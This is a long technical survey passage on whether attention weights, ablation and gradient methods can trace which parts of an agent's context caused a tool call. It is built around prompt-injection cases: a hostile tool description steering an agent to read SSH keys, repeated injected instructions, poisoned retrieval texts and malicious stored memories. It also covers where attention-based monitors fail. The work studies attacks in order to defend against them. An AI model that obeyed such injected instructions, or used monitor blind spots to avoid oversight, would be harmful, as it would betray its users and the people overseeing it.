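In some experiments, researchers set a token's weight to 0 and leave the other weights unchanged, so the output falls by exactly the token's contribution. Zeroing the line break's weight lowers the output from 0.365 to 0.225, while masking the same token raises it to 0.750. Two researchers could therefore both report "removing" the line break and disagree about whether it helped or hindered the call.

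Zeroing compares the token with nothing, while masking compares it with the rest of the context. Masking is closer to deleting the text, because a model given a shorter context also spreads its attention over what is left. But deletion shifts the positions of later tokens and changes their vectors in every layer. Zeroing also leaves the head with weights that add up to only 0.30, whereas softmax weights always add up to 1. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescaled the remaining weights in their experiments because the vector their classifier received would otherwise have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

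Attention sinks show the difference most clearly. A sink with a projected value of 0 adds nothing to the head's output, however much attention it gets. But if its weight is 0.70, masking it multiplies that output by 3.3. Go and Park found no need for a special rule to keep sinks in the cache, because their masking score already tends to rank sinks high. A monitor that filters out sinks may therefore discard tokens that have a large causal effect. The filter still makes sense for tracing a call to its source, because a sink changes the size of the head's output but supplies no information about SSH keys.

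A large weight can also go with no masking effect when vⱼ equals o, because the rest of the context would have supplied the same thing. Suppose the hostile sentence appears in two documents, and a head gives the copies weights of 0.60 and 0.30. Both have a projected value of 2, and everything else has a value of 0, so the output is 1.8. Masking the first copy lowers the output only to 1.5, and masking the second lowers it only to 1.71, but masking both lowers it to 0. The effect of masking a set of tokens is therefore not the sum of the effects of masking each one. *DropKV* (2026) extends the formula to sets by making aⱼ the total weight of the set and vⱼ its weighted average value.

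### How large the gap is in real models

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer Google trained to fill in missing words. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through its 144 attention heads and recorded each attention weight and the length of the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The lengths were typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, so for most tokens, differences in length changed the contribution by no more than about a fifth.

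BERT put large attention weights on separators, but the vectors those weights multiplied were short. This would explain an earlier finding that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. For the token that marks the end of a passage, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. It was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. BERT also reduced the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights, which a map of the weights alone would not show.

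Length also ignores direction, which can matter. *MomentKV* (2026) reports tests on Llama-3-8B of a method that shrinks the cache by keeping the tokens that had received the most attention and dropping the others. The dropped tokens held little of the attention, but their combined output pointed in a very different direction from that of the kept tokens, so the error in the attention output averaged more than 20%.

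There is also evidence that the gap often makes little practical difference. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used the masking formula to choose which tokens to keep when a model had room for only 128. Their method raised the average score on a set of long-document tasks from 35.87 to 40.28. Most of the gain, up to 39.81, came from reading attention at tokens the model generated instead of at the end of the prompt, and Bilal and colleagues describe the formula's contribution as minor. Choosing tokens by weight must therefore have given many of the same results as choosing them by masking effect. But one wrong choice could undermine an explanation of a single tool call, even if many such errors have little effect on an average over thousands of questions.

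### What happens across layers

In the first layer, the vector at the line break represents only the line break. By layer 20, it may also contain information from any earlier token, including the hostile instruction, and a head that attends to it copies whatever the vector then holds. A heat map would show the correct weight, 0.70, but would place it on the line break instead of the text the information came from. The opposite error can occur when a head attends to the word "key" in the hostile description but copies information that this position had picked up from the user's request.

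The residual stream can also carry most of a token's vector through a layer unchanged. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a token's vector after an attention step came from other tokens. Based on attention weights alone, the share in BERT was 97.1%. When they included the residual stream and the normalization step, which rescales each vector, it was 18.8%. Attention rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, which gives 48.6%, so it overstated how much each layer in BERT mixes information between tokens.

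An agent's model may well mix in more context than this. At most positions, BERT is given the word and mainly needs to preserve it, while an agent's model has to produce something new at the last token of its context. In the same experiments, BERT mixed in relatively more context at positions where the word was missing. The 18.8% figure is a reason to distrust the convention of equal halves, but it can't simply replace that convention as a constant.

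Feed-forward networks then change the mixture. They cannot bring in new text, but they can strengthen some parts of a vector and suppress others. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues compared maps of which tokens mattered before and after each step, and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. In GPT-2, which generates text from left to right as agents' models do, the feed-forward networks changed the maps by 0.15 on average and the normalization steps by 0.38. Some layers changed them much more than others. The surrounding steps also partly undid the feed-forward networks' changes, so a large change inside a layer may not remain at the end of that layer.

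The effects of different heads can also cancel. If masking the hostile instruction lowers one head's output along u by 0.40 and raises another's by 0.35, the net change is only −0.05, even though both heads attend to the instruction. Go and Park point out that when a token is masked for several heads, the changes in their outputs add as vectors. The sum of the sizes of those changes is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the total change. An attention score averaged over heads has this problem in a worse form, because attention weights are never negative and so cannot reflect the cancellation.

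### What an absence of attention can rule out

Attention weights can still rule out an effect in one case. In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, since the feed-forward networks, normalization steps and residual stream all work on one token at a time. The content of a span can therefore reach the tool call only along chains of attention. In such a chain, a token after the span attends to it in one layer, a later token attends to that one in a higher layer, and so on up to the position where the model writes the call. If every such chain contains a weight of exactly 0, changing the words in the span cannot change the probability of the call in that pass through the model.

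Exact zeros are rare, however, because softmax produces only positive numbers. A weight is exactly 0 only when something forces it to be, such as a ban on attending to later tokens, a limited attention window, or an analyst's mask. A zero in a log may be a tiny number that the software rounded down. In practice, the guarantee supports experiments that deliberately block attention, but it seldom lets an analyst rule out a span's influence from recorded weights.

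A small weight does not rule out a large effect. In the worked example, "key" had a weight of 0.05 and supplied most of the output. Many small weights can also add up over a long span or hundreds of heads. Even a small effect can decide the action if two tools are nearly tied. If ReadFile scores 5.00 and CreateDirectory 4.95, and the agent always takes the higher score, a change of 0.06 is enough to switch tools.

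The guarantee holds only within one forward pass, and only for models of the standard design. If the agent summarised a hostile page an hour ago, the summary can still affect its actions now, even if the model no longer attends to the page. In hybrid models, influence can also pass through layers that have no attention weights to record.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued about much of this before agents existed, and people still cite both sides as if the matter were settled. The argument began with *Attention is not Explanation* by Jain and Wallace (2019), who mainly studied small classifiers built on recurrent networks. Such a network reads a text word by word in both directions, keeping a running summary, and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews,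 sorting news stories, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about short texts.

#### Comparing rankings and swapping weights

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures of importance: a gradient-based score and the change in the answer when they left a word out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With recurrent networks, attention's average τ across the tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leaving words out. On film reviews, the value for gradients was 0.37, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by guessing.

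They then tested whether other attention weights would have produced the same answer. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times, and in another they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In both experiments, different weights often gave nearly the same answer. For one negative review, the model had attended to "waste", but the search found weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same output. They concluded that a heat map highlighting either word would be misleading. Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. A few telltale words in the notes decided the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

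Such alternatives are easy to find because different sets of weights can give the same average. In the example with the line break, weights of 0, 0.932 and 0.068 put no attention on the line break and also give an output of 0.365. A text of 179 words, the average length of the film reviews, allows many more such alternatives. And if the recurrent network has spread the same information over all the word vectors, every projected value is about equal to o, so any set of weights gives about the same output.

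#### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith asked the narrower question of whether attention identifies which inputs to the attention layer matter. They took models that classified product reviews or sorted questions by topic, erased selected attention weights, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. In one set of models, the attention layer assigned weights to sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Erasing the most-attended sentence changed the class more often than erasing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the documents, neither erasure changed the class.

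They then erased inputs in ranked order, from the top down, until the predicted class changed. The better the ranking, the fewer erasures this should take. Ranking by attention usually took fewer than a random order but more than ranking by gradients. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, gradients needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did. Without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had seen the same pattern. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Much of the problem thus came from the step before attention, which had moved information away from the words it came from.

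Jain and Wallace conceded that a long tail of irrelevant words might lower τ artificially. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided this by considering only the word that the model's confidence depended on most. They found it by masking each word in turn, then checked where it ranked by attention. Ordinary attention still failed on one of their tasks, but it became faithful when they also trained it on words that people had marked as the reasons for each answer. The weakness therefore came at least partly from how the models were trained.

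#### The reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the test with swapped weights. Its main objection was that the part of the network that computes the weights is trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that part and chosen new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation for an answer does not make the first one false.

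They backed this up with four tests. One replaced the learned weights with equal ones throughout training. On the two news tasks, accuracy barely fell. F1, a combined measure of precision and completeness, went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them. They set both tasks aside, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody deliberately changes them. They varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes look less remarkable.

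In the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it reached an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. They then trained a complete model to match the original's answers while keeping its attention as different as possible. This partly worked, and on film reviews the new model matched the original's accuracy with an attention divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. Its answers were closest to the original's when its attention was also closest. The weights from such models mostly worked poorly in the simpler model, which reached an F1 of only 0.503 with them on the diabetes task.

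The objection about cutting the link succeeds. If the question is what a model drew on in a particular run, it hardly matters that weights it would never have computed could have produced the same output. But this only rebuts one argument against attention, and doesn't show that attention explains the output. If the weights help a second model, they pick out informative words, but the first model might still have relied on others. If equal weights do just as well, a different model could manage without attention, but the model under study may still have used it. Even the trained imitator is hard to interpret, as Tutek and Šnajder found when they repeated the experiment, because a model that must copy another's mistakes is likely to pick up the same patterns and so similar attention. The reply also doesn't refute the results on rankings and erased weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised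 caution to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

Later work found that the answer also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the imitation method to question answering and to inference between sentences, and the method failed to produce different attention. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare two texts. This is mildly encouraging for agents that match requests to tool descriptions, since they are also comparing texts.

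### What carries over to agents

In the recurrent classifiers the dispute was about, a word with an attention weight of exactly 0 could still affect the answer, because the recurrent network had already carried its information to neighbouring words. A transformer moves information between words only through attention, so blocking attention to a span in every layer and head cuts off its text.

An agent's model is harder to interpret than a recurrent classifier in other respects. A recurrent classifier mixed the words once and then attended to them once, so each text had a single set of weights to test. A transformer mixes its tokens again in every layer, and each head has its own set of weights. There is no single heat map to shuffle or replace, and results for one layer don't extend to the others. Serrano and Smith warned that their findings might not hold for models with several heads or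 for attention in lower layers.

A film-review classifier also has only two possible outputs, and many different weighted averages lead to the same one. An agent's tool call is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a file path must be exactly right. It should be harder to shift attention without changing such an output. But a changed output is also weaker evidence that the altered weights were important, since almost any interference might change a token somewhere. Serrano and Smith expected this problem for models that generate text, and suggested that researchers would need a threshold for what counts as a meaningful change.

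None of the 2019 experiments involved anyone trying to deceive a monitor of an agent. Their alternative weights showed that an input's attention weight need not match its effect on the output, but it would take separate evidence to show whether an attacker or a developer can create that mismatch on purpose in a large model. Ordinary use also needs its own evidence, because a τ of 0.37 on film reviews is not an estimate of how well attention ranks the tool descriptions in Qwen3-8b's context by their effect. Measuring that requires removing the descriptions and observing what the model does.

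## Testing attention scores by removing parts of the context

Ablation means removing or masking part of the context and measuring how the model's output changes. It is the most direct check on an attention score because it measures causal influence. But it takes much more computation than reading attention weights, so researchers have tried to train attention scores to predict ablation results.

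### One removal, step by step

The analyst divides the saved context into spans, removes one, and runs the model on the remaining context followed by the saved tool call. Without generating new text, the model computes a probability for each token of the call in a single forward pass. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the call without that span. Doing this separately for each span, which researchers call leave-one-out, takes one pass per span plus one for the full context.

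The product is tiny for a long call, so most researchers compare logarithms. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, also divide by |a|, the number of tokens in the call, so that long calls don't get larger scores just for being long:

s(S) = (1/|a|) · [log P(a | C) − log P(a | C without S)]

An analyst can remove the span by deleting its text or by masking it in every head of every layer. Masking keeps later tokens at their original positions.

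### Measuring how well a score predicts removals

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, judge attribution scores by two measures. The first is the top-k drop:

log P(a | C) − log P(a | C without the k highest-scoring spans)

A good score finds the spans that matter, so removing them produces a large drop. The second, the linear datamodeling score or LDS, tests all the scores together. The analyst removes m random sets of spans and records the probability of the call each time. Write vᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = 1 if span i stays in ablation j and 0 if it goes, and τᵢ for the attribution score of span i. Then

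LDS = ρ( P(a | C, v⁽ʲ⁾), Σᵢ τᵢvᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ ), over j = 1, …, m

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities put the ablations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The invented probabilities for the SSH key case, with a weather tool added, illustrate both measures. With the full context, the call to ReadFile has a probability of 0.90. To keep the example short, each ablation removes only one span.

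| Span removed | Its attention score | Sum of the remaining scores | Probability of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather tool's description | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| User's request | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| ReadFile's own description | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Hostile description | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The attention score ranks the hostile description first, so its top-1 drop is log(0.90/0.01), or 4.5. A score that ranked the weather tool first would have a top-1 drop of 0.02. The sums put the four ablations in the right order, except that they swap the last two, so the LDS is 0.8.

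The largest possible top-1 drop in this example is 6.8, which a score would get by ranking ReadFile's own harmless description first. This is because both measures give higher values for ranking influential spans first, whether or not those spans are malicious.

### Fitting a model to random ablations

Leave-one-out tests spans only one at a time. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead removes many random sets and fits a simple model to the results. Each span stays or goes with probability ½. For each ablation, the method records the probability p of the output and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better. It then looks for numbers b and wᵢ such that

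log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

and uses wᵢ as the score of span i. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, sets most of the wᵢ to zero. This lets the method work with fewer ablations than there are spans, provided that the output depends on only a few of them.

This model may suit a tool call less well than an answer to a question. If the call needs both the hostile description and ReadFile's own, removing either one makes the call very unlikely, whatever else remains. About three quarters of random ablations remove at least one, so only about eight of 32 would show whether any other span matters.

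The fitted model also applies to only one output. The next tool call has different spans, so the analyst must fit a new model using at least 32 new passes.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, to pay for the ablations once. It keeps the linear model but computes the score of each span from its attention weights:

wᵢ = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(Sᵢ)

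Here Aₗₕ(Sᵢ) is the attention that head h of layer l gives to span i, summed over the tokens of the span and averaged over the output tokens. The coefficient θₗₕ sets that head's weight. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 coefficients. They start equal, which is the same as plain averaging, and training adjusts them to improve the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of ablations.

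Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate model with 32 ablations for each output would take the same number of passes after 2,000 outputs, so AT2 saves computation when explaining more outputs than that.

They tested AT2 on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarised news articles and answered questions from documents. They also used it to trace DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's final answers back to the model's own chain of thought. Each dataset supplied 400 test examples. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 performed about as well as models fitted separately to each output using many ablations, and consistently better than plain averaging or a gradient score.

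Plain averaging of attention weights did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Earlier work on ContextCite also found that averaging was nearly as good as ablation for some models and very inaccurate for others. An operator can't tell from the attention weights alone which kind of model they have.

The large learned coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers on Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across layers on the other two models. The bell curve that MINDGUARD places over the middle layers might therefore suit one model much better than another, and testing this would require ablations.

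AT2 transferred well in some respects. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The coefficients also worked for whole sentences, although training had ablated individual tokens. On 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from two passages, the model answered better when given only the passages that AT2 scored highest. The gain was larger than with plain averaging or with separate models fitted to 32 ablations.

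AT2 runs fast enough to use in a monitor. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. That makes it at least 64 times as fast as 32 ablations. It was more than eight times as fast as a backward pass, which gradient scores need.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea to regions of an image, using one attention feature per head and a learned estimate of the ablation effect. The estimator trains only on examples that the model answered correctly. A monitor for hijacked agents could not use the same restriction, because it most needs to explain incorrect calls.

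### Spans that each suffice and spans that need each other

AT2 and ContextCite both add up the separate effects of spans. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation because spans can interact. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two kinds of interaction that cause most of the problems.

Suppose a user asks when the second season of the series Andor comes out. One document states the date, 22 April 2025, and another contains an injected instruction to output the same date. Removing either document leaves the answer unchanged because the other is enough, so in a leave-one-out test neither appears to matter.

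Suppose instead that one document says Alice is taller than Bob, another says Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. The model can't reach this conclusion if either document is removed, so leave-one-out gives each of them full credit. Testing the model with one document at a time gives the opposite results, identifying both Andor documents but neither of the documents about height.

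Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the usual compromise. The analyst adds the spans to the context in a random order, records how much the probability rises as each one joins, and averages over many orders. For two spans that raise the probability of a call from 0.01 to 0.90, the three tests give:

| | Leave-one-out, each span | Span on its own | Shapley value, each span | To prevent the call, remove |
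|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either span suffices | 0 | 0.89 | 0.445 | both |
| The call needs both | 0.89 | 0 | 0.445 | either |

Shapley values divide the credit evenly and add up to the total, but they are the same in both cases. An operator who has only the Shapley values can't tell whether deleting one poisoned document would have stopped the call. To find out, the operator needs the results of removing the spans separately and together.

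The main obstacle is the number of possible groups, since twenty spans have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. TracLLM narrows the search by testing groups first. With a context of 112 passages, it would begin with eight groups of 14, keep the five that contribute most, split each of these in half, and repeat until it has five single passages. It runs this search three times, once with leave-one-out scoring, once scoring each group on its own, and once with a version of Shapley values that averages only the largest 20% of the increases. It then gives each passage its highest score from the three searches and names the five passages that score highest.

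### Tracing injected text in long contexts

TracLLM still needs as much computation as hundreds of forward passes for one long context. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), from the same group, tried to get similar results from attention. They argue that a plain average falls short because most tokens in a passage carry little useful signal, and because attention to the important ones decreases when several passages say the same thing. If m tokens have identical keys, a head must give them identical weights, so none can receive more than 1/m.

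AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five most-attended tokens in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. If the context contains five copies of an instruction, a sample holds two of them on average, so each copy receives a larger share of the attention.

The tokens that receive the most attention in a passage are often full stops and other attention sinks. *AttnTrace* suggests that these tokens gather information from the sentence before them, and treats them as the best evidence about a passage. MINDGUARD deletes many of them as noise. Both approaches can be right for their purposes, because a heavily attended full stop at the end of a hostile sentence helps identify the passage but does little to identify which words in it mattered.

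The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker inserted the same instruction five times at random places in a long document. In the second, an attacker planted five false texts in a database, and the model retrieved 50 texts from it. Each method selected five passages, and its precision is the share of these that came from the attacker. The table gives results for one dataset for each kind of attack.

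| Method | Precision, injected instructions | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 8.5 |

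Leave-one-out does badly because the attacker's passages reinforce each other. Removing one of five copies changes little, so its scores are correct as measures of single removals. These tests measure whether a method finds the attacker's text, which is what an investigator wants, whereas AT2 learned to predict ablation effects.

That difference may explain part of AT2's mixed results. AT2 beat plain averaging on all three datasets of injected instructions but did worse on all three datasets of false texts. *AttnTrace* attributes this to diluted attention and to coefficients that don't suit every task. An operator who calibrates the heads on ordinary questions can therefore get a worse tracer than one who doesn't calibrate them.

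Testing each passage on its own was fast and nearly as good as TracLLM in this test, but only because each malicious passage was enough to cause the output by itself. *TracLLM* also describes a two-part attack, in which one passage gives Bob's favourite phrase and another tells the model to ignore the question and output that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, testing passages individually found 14% of the malicious ones, and TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace found 98% in a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B. Attention works well for finding joint causes, presumably because the model has to attend to both passages to produce the output.

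#### Removing what the method found

The best evidence in both papers comes from removing the five passages a method had identified and running the model again. With three injected instructions per document, the attack succeeded in 77% of cases before removal, 3% after removing the passages TracLLM identified, and 1% after removing those AttnTrace identified. Because the passages are removed together, the test works even when some are redundant. If the output stays the same, the analyst can search again among the remaining passages. On documents with ten injected instructions, TracLLM needed 2.11 rounds on average.

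The same check works when the investigator can't see inside the model. AttnTrace ran GPT-5's context and output through Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy and used Llama's attention weights to choose passages. Removing those passages cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This showed that GPT-5 had relied on them, which Llama's attention weights alone could not have shown.

*TracLLM* includes one test on an agent, which handles health records and draws on 50 stored experiences, three of them malicious. Removing five experiences cut one attack's success rate from 93% to zero. Five chosen at random would include all three malicious ones only about once in 2,000 tries.

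### Ablation on agents' actions

Larger studies of agents appeared in 2026. One of them, *The Why Behind the Action*, first adds the parts of a run in order and scores each by how much it raises the likelihood of the action. It then alters the highest-scoring parts sentence by sentence to find the text responsible.

Chen and colleagues compared this kind of gradual addition with leave-one-out on about 1,350 agent runs, each labelled with one main cause. A language model helped produce the labels, and people reviewed them. On AgentDojo, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first for 60% of unsafe actions and 37% of legitimate ones, while gradual addition did so for 35% of unsafe actions and 62% of legitimate ones. Leave-one-out may do worse on legitimate actions because their labelled cause is often the user's request, and the agent's earlier steps may reveal so much about the request that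 removing it changes little. Neither method is reliable enough to establish what caused a particular call, although problems with the labels may explain some of the disagreement.

The study includes no attention score, so we can't tell from it whether attention would have predicted either result. Gao and colleagues train a detector on attention in tool calls, but they use marked instructions as labels instead of ablation effects. They also acknowledge that attention doesn't directly indicate influence. No one seems to have done a comparison like the AT2 paper's on agents' tool calls yet.

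Tool calls may be harder to explain from attention scores. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) examined 198 calls in which a model had chosen the wrong tool. In 80% of them, the correct tool's description had received the most attention of any candidate's, compared with 21% by chance. In those cases, an attention heat map would have highlighted a tool the model did not call.

This matches another limitation that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe. Attention helps form the probabilities of all next tokens, including the ones the model doesn't pick. If ReadFile has a probability of 0.5 and CreateDirectory 0.4, the model probably attends to text that supports each of them. Ablation avoids this problem because it measures the probability of the call the model actually made.

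### Unnatural contexts and indirect causes

Removing context can also create inputs the model would never see in use. Without the user's request, an agent has no task, so its probability of reading a key may be a poor measure of what the request contributed. Randomly removing individual tokens, as in AT2's training, leaves broken sentences. *AttnTrace* suggests that the probabilities in such tests are noisy partly because they depend on context length, which would make the results of every removal-based method less precise.

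The usual remedy is to replace the span with other text. In the SSH key case, an analyst could swap the hostile instruction for an equally long one that tells the agent to read a README file. The context would still look normal, but the agent might keep calling ReadFile because of the new instruction. The test would then show where the path came from but not why the agent chose that tool. A different replacement, such as a sentence about the tool's licence, could give a different result. Trying five replacements for each of 20 spans takes 100 passes instead of 20, and the analyst has to justify the wording of each replacement.

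Some spans have more than one function. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of an agent that writes database queries, points out that a tool can be the agent's only way to observe its environment. Removing the tool takes away both an action and everything the tool would have shown the agent, so a large effect doesn't prove that the agent needed the action itself.

A span can also affect a call only indirectly, through another span. If the agent copied the hostile instruction into its notes, removing the original but leaving the notes may hardly change the call, even though the instruction caused it. In 38% to 44% of the unsafe runs that Chen and colleagues studied, depending on the source, the annotators marked intermediate steps through which the agent carried out the unsafe action. Removing the instruction together with its copies shows their joint effect, but the analyst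 has to find every copy. To see the effect of the original alone, the analyst would have to replay the run from the point where the instruction first appeared.

### What AT2's success supports

On Phi-3.5-mini, a plain average of the attention weights poorly predicted the effect of removing parts of the context, while a weighted sum of the same weights predicted it well. The attention weights therefore contained information about influence, spread unevenly over the heads. This justifies using attention as an input to a calibrated estimate, but it doesn't make raw attention weights faithful, because the coefficients in the weighted sum came from 64,000 interventions on the model.

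The calibrated coefficients are also specific to one model, so an operator would need new ones, or at least a new test, after an update. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained theirs on data that included no tool calls or attacks. Anyone relying on AT2 for an agent should collect contexts and calls from that agent, including hijacked ones, run the ablations, and check the predictions on cases left out of the training. If spans in those contexts often duplicate or depend on each other, the test should remove groups of spans as well.

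A high average LDS doesn't guarantee that the attention score is accurate for a single disputed call, but it is practical for the operator to test one call directly by removing spans from its context. Leave-one-out on a context with 20 spans takes 21 forward passes, plus a few more to test suspicious groups of spans. The operator can compute a calibrated attention score on every call to choose which spans to remove, then base any accusation against a tool's author on the results of removing them.

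## Comparing attention with gradient-based attributions

Ablation takes one forward pass for every span, while a gradient needs only a single backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, computing how sensitive the output is to each number along the way. In tests on language models, plain gradients have less support than their reputation suggests. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often consider them more faithful than attention because they track this sensitivity directly, but the better results mostly come from methods that combine gradients with attention or change how the backward pass works.

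### A slope and a whole change

Let z be the score to explain, such as the log probability of a tool call, and xⱼ the vector that represents token j at the model's input. The gradient gⱼ = ∂z/∂xⱼ contains the slope of z along each number in xⱼ. Analysts usually turn it into a single score for the token in one of these ways:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖gⱼ‖ |
| Gradient times input | xⱼ · gⱼ |
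| Integrated gradients | (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ gⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt |

The gradient norm shows how fast z would change if the token's vector moved slightly in the direction that affects z most. Gradient times input estimates how much z would fall if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant, which it often doesn't. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason gradients don't predict the results of interventions, which make much larger changes than the tiny ones a slope describes.

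Gradient times input can give a decisive input a low score when the function has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and small changes in the input barely affect the output. For example, at x = 5, the function f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ has a value of 0.993 and a slope of 0.007. Setting x to 0 takes the value to 0, yet gradient times input gives x a score of only 0.034. A hostile instruction could behave in the same way if it is much more forceful than it needs to be. Weakening it slightly would change nothing, even though removing it would prevent the call.

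Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real one. With a baseline of 0, the score in the example is 0.993, which is the whole change in the output. The method also works when either of two inputs is enough on its own, as in f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) with both inputs at 1. The gradient and leave-one-out give each input 0, while integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give each 0.5.

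A drawback of this method is that the analyst has to choose a baseline. Changing the baseline from 0 to 4 in the first example lowers the score from 0.993 to 0.012. Words have no natural zero, so an analyst might use zero vectors, padding tokens or a neutral sentence. Most points on the line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any text. The method also needs a forward and a backward pass at every point. Huang and Chan (2026) used 16 points in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

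Attention heads saturate too. In the earlier example of one head and three tokens, increasing the match sⱼ of a token slightly changes the head's output at the rate

∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

Masking the token changes the output by aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) · (o − vⱼ). The slope is therefore 1 − aⱼ times the masking effect, with the opposite sign because masking lowers the match. For "key", with a weight of 0.05, the slope has a size of 0.182 and the masking effect 0.191, so the gradient is a good estimate. For the line break, with a weight of 0.70, the sizes are 0.116 and 0.385. At a weight of 0.99, the slope would be only a hundredth of the masking effect. The gradient underestimates the effect of masking a token most when the head gives that token most of its attention.

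### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through the model one layer at a time, rather than using a single slope for the whole model. It divides the output score among the last layer's inputs according to their contributions, then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the tokens. The total of these shares, called relevance, should stay the same throughout. In a linear layer that computes zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼxⱼ, input j receives a fraction wₖⱼxⱼ/zₖ of output k's relevance.

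This rule doesn't cover attention, where a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for attention in *AttnLRP*. When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, each receives half of the product's relevance. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the query and the key, so a token can receive relevance for attracting attention as well as for the information it supplied. In the three-token example, the token "key" contributed 0.20 of the output of 0.365, so its value vector and its attention weight would each receive 0.10. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version of this calculation, which multiplies gradient by input using modified gradient rules and takes one backward pass.

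Early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers skipped the feed-forward networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Later versions left out the part of the model that represents token order, which *Revisiting LRP* adds.

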